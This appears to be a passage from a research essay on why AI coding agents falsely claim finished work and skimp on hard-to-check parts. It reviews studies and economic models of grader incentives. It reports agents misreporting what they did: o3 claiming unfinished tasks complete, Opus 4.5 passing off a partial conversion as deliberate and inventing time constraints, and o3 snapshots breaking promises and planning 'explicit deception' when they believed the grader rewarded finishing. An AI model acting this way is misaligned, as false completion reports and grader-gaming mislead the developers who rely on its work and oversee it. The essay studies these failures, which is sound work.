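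Gong and colleagues read 432 pull request descriptions that partly or wholly mismatched the code changes. The most common problem (45%) was a claimed change that the agent hadn't made, though some of these were probably abandoned drafts rather than false reports. GitHub's Copilot produced 234 of the 406 clear mismatches, and maintainers accepted eight of those 234. The researchers advise reviewers to watch for pull requests with no changes and for placeholder text such as "I'm starting to work on it".

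### What session logs miss

A log can show that a claim was false only if it also contains the evidence. If the developer in the "10/10 tasks" case had stopped after the agent's answer, the log would have ended with what looked like a successful review. Yang's random sample doesn't depend on complaints, but the researchers had only the transcripts and couldn't run the software. Omissions are even harder to find because, as Zhang notes, detecting them means checking the entire transcript for something that should be there but isn't.

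Many users who notice a problem never mention it. They may fix the code themselves, undo the change or give up. Developers objected to a false report in at most 18% of the sessions Tang's team studied, while Yang's team read only one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of those reports. The two samples differ, and some of the unfaithful claims were too minor to complain about, but the gap suggests that developers never object to a large share of false claims.

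The logging tool behind SWE-chat publishes a session's record alongside the code that the developer saves to the project. Yang and colleagues point out that a session may leave no record if the developer abandoned its output, so the worst sessions are probably under-represented.

Almost all of this evidence comes from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs. The exceptions are Transluce's own sessions and the 886 that Anthropic reviewed internally. Companies with private code may have stricter reviews, different tools and mistakes with more serious consequences. The rate of overselling was much lower in Transluce's sessions, which shows that results from public projects can differ greatly from the rate inside a particular organisation.

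## Explanations for uneven effort and false completion claims

Session logs record what agents did and reported, but not why. Training may have rewarded agents for appearing to succeed. Agents may have picked up habits from short tasks, where a claim to have finished is nearly always true. Or they may be unable to tell correct work from incorrect work. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent, and training rewards could have produced the habits.

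### How training can reward a convincing report

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a set of tests, another model or both) scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the whole attempt gets one score, a high score reinforces the closing message along with the code.

Suppose an agent in training attempts the ten invoicing changes twice and makes only eight each time. It reports the two missing changes after the first attempt but writes "All done" after the second. A grader that reads the report and checks a few of the changes may well score the second attempt higher. Training then makes that kind of closing message more likely, whether or not the model represents it as false.

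OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its model o3, which sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models may learn to trick fallible graders because doing so successfully earns a high reward. OpenAI trained o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, to report when it couldn't complete a task, much as it had trained Codex. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for gpt-5-thinking on coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, and from 61% to 11% on tasks with broken browsing tools. The two models differ in other ways too, so the new training may not account for the whole drop. Even if it did, that wouldn't prove that rewards for tricking graders caused the false claims.

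OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a later method that scores honesty separately. The model writes a "confession", an account of how well it complied with its instructions. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt suspects that poor grading also explains problems with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a pattern the paper calls "apparent-success-seeking". In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. It wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. Opus 4.5 reported this as an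 "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

The parts that agents skipped were typically harder and not easy to check automatically. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out whatever was likely to fail visibly and not mentioning the omission. His essay draws on personal experience with unusually long, hard jobs, and he concedes that many of the examples could instead reflect the agents' limited ability.

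### Effort when the score leaves something out

Economists have studied the same problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and whose pay rises in proportion to measured output. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. A fixed wage can then be better for the employer than a bonus. One of their examples is teachers who are paid according to test scores and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

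*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a machine, in place of a human worker, that optimises a stated goal. A person values several attributes of the world, but the goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. Under fairly general conditions, a machine that keeps optimising pushes the omitted attributes to their lowest possible values, and the person can end up much worse off than at the start. The person does better if they can revise the goal along the way.

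A small example combines the two ideas. An agent has ten hours to divide between a new feature, which the grader always tests, and error handling, which the grader inspects with probability q. With x hours on the feature and y on error handling, the value to the user and the expected score are

$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad S = \sqrt{x} + q\sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 10.$$

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The score is highest when y/x = q².

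| Chance of inspection | Hours on the feature | Hours on error handling | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 33% | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Halving the chance of inspection cuts the time spent on error handling by more than half, from five hours to two.

A false claim takes almost no time, so a different calculation applies. Suppose that claiming to have finished the error handling gains g points if nobody inspects it and loses f points if an inspection exposes the claim. The claim raises the expected score when

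$$(1-q)\,g > q f.$$

If the grader inspects one claim in ten, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain to remove the incentive.

The example assumes that the two tasks share a fixed budget, that work on one doesn't help the other, and that training has brought the agent close to the highest-scoring behavior. The second assumption often fails because an agent that tests its own code will probably score better on the grader's tests too, so training can encourage verification that no grader looks at. The example also gives the agent no reason to stop before the ten hours are up. To explain early stopping, continuing must have some disadvantage, such as a penalty for length or a risk that the harness cuts the run off, both of which Greenblatt suggests as possibilities.

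### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model trained on such scores might repeat what worked, or it might form beliefs about the grader and adjust to them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wrote thousands of invented documents in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, beliefs about the grader are influencing the code.

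The researchers applied this to four snapshots of o3 taken during its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of those other three against each other.

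The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

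The difference grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later snapshots absorb the documents better, and judged that none adequately explained the change.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes earns a reward. It is only indirect evidence about the agents developers use, because OpenAI never released these snapshots, and breaking a promise about a tool is different from claiming unfinished work is complete. There is some evidence from a released model, Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering the model away from its internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

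### Habits from short tasks

When a coding agent fixes a small bug, it edits the code, runs the tests and reports that the job is done. That report is usually true, so a model could learn to finish with it without learning to check it against the request. If the task were to review 240 proofs, the same report would often be false.

No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation directly. It would fit the results of OverclaimBench, where how often agents falsely claimed a full review hardly depended on how much they had seen. But agents trained to write complete-looking reports would behave the same way.

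Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window filled up. In training, a run that hit the limit may have failed, which would make finishing early a useful habit. The model might keep this habit even when a harness compacts the conversation and removes that risk. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop early only after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. This is later than Opus 4.5 but still well short of the newer model's limit, so approaching the limit can't fully explain early stopping, at least for Opus 4.6.

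A model might also learn a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any wider tendency to please graders. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, includes a task in which the agent has to make a chart draw in under 150 milliseconds. The project's automatic checks cover neither the speed nor the chart's appearance, so an agent can mark failed work as ready for review. The paper describes rates of bad behaviour that are correlated across tasks. Unrelated habits wouldn't obviously produce this correlation, but a general tendency or a common cause, such as the developer's priorities, would.

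### Not knowing that the work is wrong

An agent that can't recognise a mistake will report success by error rather than deception, and BOBA-Bench's reviewers were barely better than guessing at telling wrong code from right. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) shows that low effort and low ability can occur together. It compared AI reviews of instruction files for agents with the problems that human reviewers had found. Codex did worst, and 141 of its 446 reviews (32%) were one-sentence dismissals that never discussed the instructions. Longer reviews alone would evidently not have closed the gap with human reviewers, because Claude and OpenCode wrote substantive reviews and still caught less than 4% of the problems. In one case, OpenCode praised a file for its correct folder structure when the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

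Inability is a poor explanation when an agent misreports its own actions, because its transcript records them. In Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues' *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, which gave them a direct reason to look back at what they had done. Inability is a natural explanation when an agent's code passes a weak test and the agent believes the code works.

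Greenblatt found that agents that had left work unfinished typically admitted it immediately when asked whether they had completed the full instructions. But the question may have hinted that something was missing. Greenblatt also describes an agent that was asked to look for issues and assumed there had to be one. A proper test would ask the same question of agents that had finished everything and count how many wrongly said no.

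### Telling an agent that nobody will review its work

The three explanations differ in how agents should react when circumstances change:

| Change | If the agent adjusts to a grader | If it follows a habit | If it can't judge the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes to believe the grader wants something else | It does what the grader wants | No change | No change |
| It comes to believe nobody will inspect the work | Less effort on the hidden parts | No change | No change |
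| Someone asks whether everything is done | It admits gaps if it expects a check | It may notice and admit gaps | It repeats the mistake |

The o3 experiment concerns the first row. Xinya Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) bears on the second. Du ran it after posts in late November 2026 alleged that Claude models sabotage AI research, one of which reached 1.2 million views. The study kept the tasks the same and changed only what Claude Code was told about the use of its work. According to Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, the expanded version covers 855 sessions and four descriptions:

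- the task alone;
- the code will become training data for a new model;
- the code will become training data, and no human will review it;
- the code will become training data, and a staff engineer will review every line and sign off by name.

One task was to write faster code for a graphics chip. A session passed this task only if the code compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than the original. The other task was to find a planted bug in a small program that trains a language model.

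Claude Code did not reduce its effort when it was told that nobody would review its code. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten sessions on the graphics task passed, regardless of what the agent was told about review. Sessions with no promised review took 25% longer and used 22% more model turns. Sessions with the named reviewer were slightly shorter, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The agent fixed the planted bug in all 162 sessions.

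In an initial run with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate for unreviewed work was 25% lower than for the task alone. But the limit affected the descriptions unevenly, presumably because it cut off more of the longer sessions, and the gap was smaller and inconclusive in the larger rerun. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 295 sessions on Claude Opus 5.5, and likewise concludes that the results didn't demonstrate sabotage.

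The agent spent more time on work it expected no one to inspect, whereas the two-task example predicts it would spend less. Du suggests that the agent may spend more time checking but leaves the cause open. The unreviewed sessions mentioned training data and the plain ones did not, so the named-reviewer sessions, which also mentioned it, are a better comparison. The agent also worked longer when it expected no human review than it did in the named-reviewer sessions.

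This result counts against a simple form of the inspection theory, but only to a limited extent. An agent that expects no human review may still expect automatic tests, and could easily expect someone to time the code. Both tasks have a single goal that the agent can check for itself, whereas the theory is about parts of a job that a grader is likely to miss. Pass rates were 90% and 100%, so any difference in quality would have been hard to detect. The agent also may not have believed what it read. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

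The study didn't score completion reports either, so it can't show whether agents make more false claims when they expect no review. A better test would give the agent a long list of changes, tell it which ones someone will review, and compare its work and its report on those changes with its work and report on the rest.

### What can be said about intent

The available experiments are more useful for ruling out explanations of particular cases than for finding one that covers them all. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped some *WideSWE* repositories in joint runs but got them right in separate ones, which inability can't explain, though a misunderstanding could. Late snapshots of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed about the grader, which habit alone can't explain. For most false reports by released agents, nobody has run an experiment that could distinguish a habit from an adjustment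 to graders. The way agents follow visible tests doesn't settle the question either, because an agent that honestly took the tests as a description of what the user wanted would do the same.

The clearest sign of deliberate deception is in the reasoning of one of the altered o3 snapshots, which includes a plan to make the promise and then break it, and calls this "explicit deception". The researchers had trained the model on invented documents about this kind of conflict, and they chose the transcript as an illustration. Greenblatt, by contrast, had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and attributes their behaviour to a jumble of learned tendencies rather than a coherent goal or sabotage.

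An agent's own explanation of its behavior is weak evidence of the cause. Opus 4.5 sometimes blamed nonexistent time constraints for stopping, and when questioned, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt doubts that this answer is much more informative than another model's guess from the same transcript.
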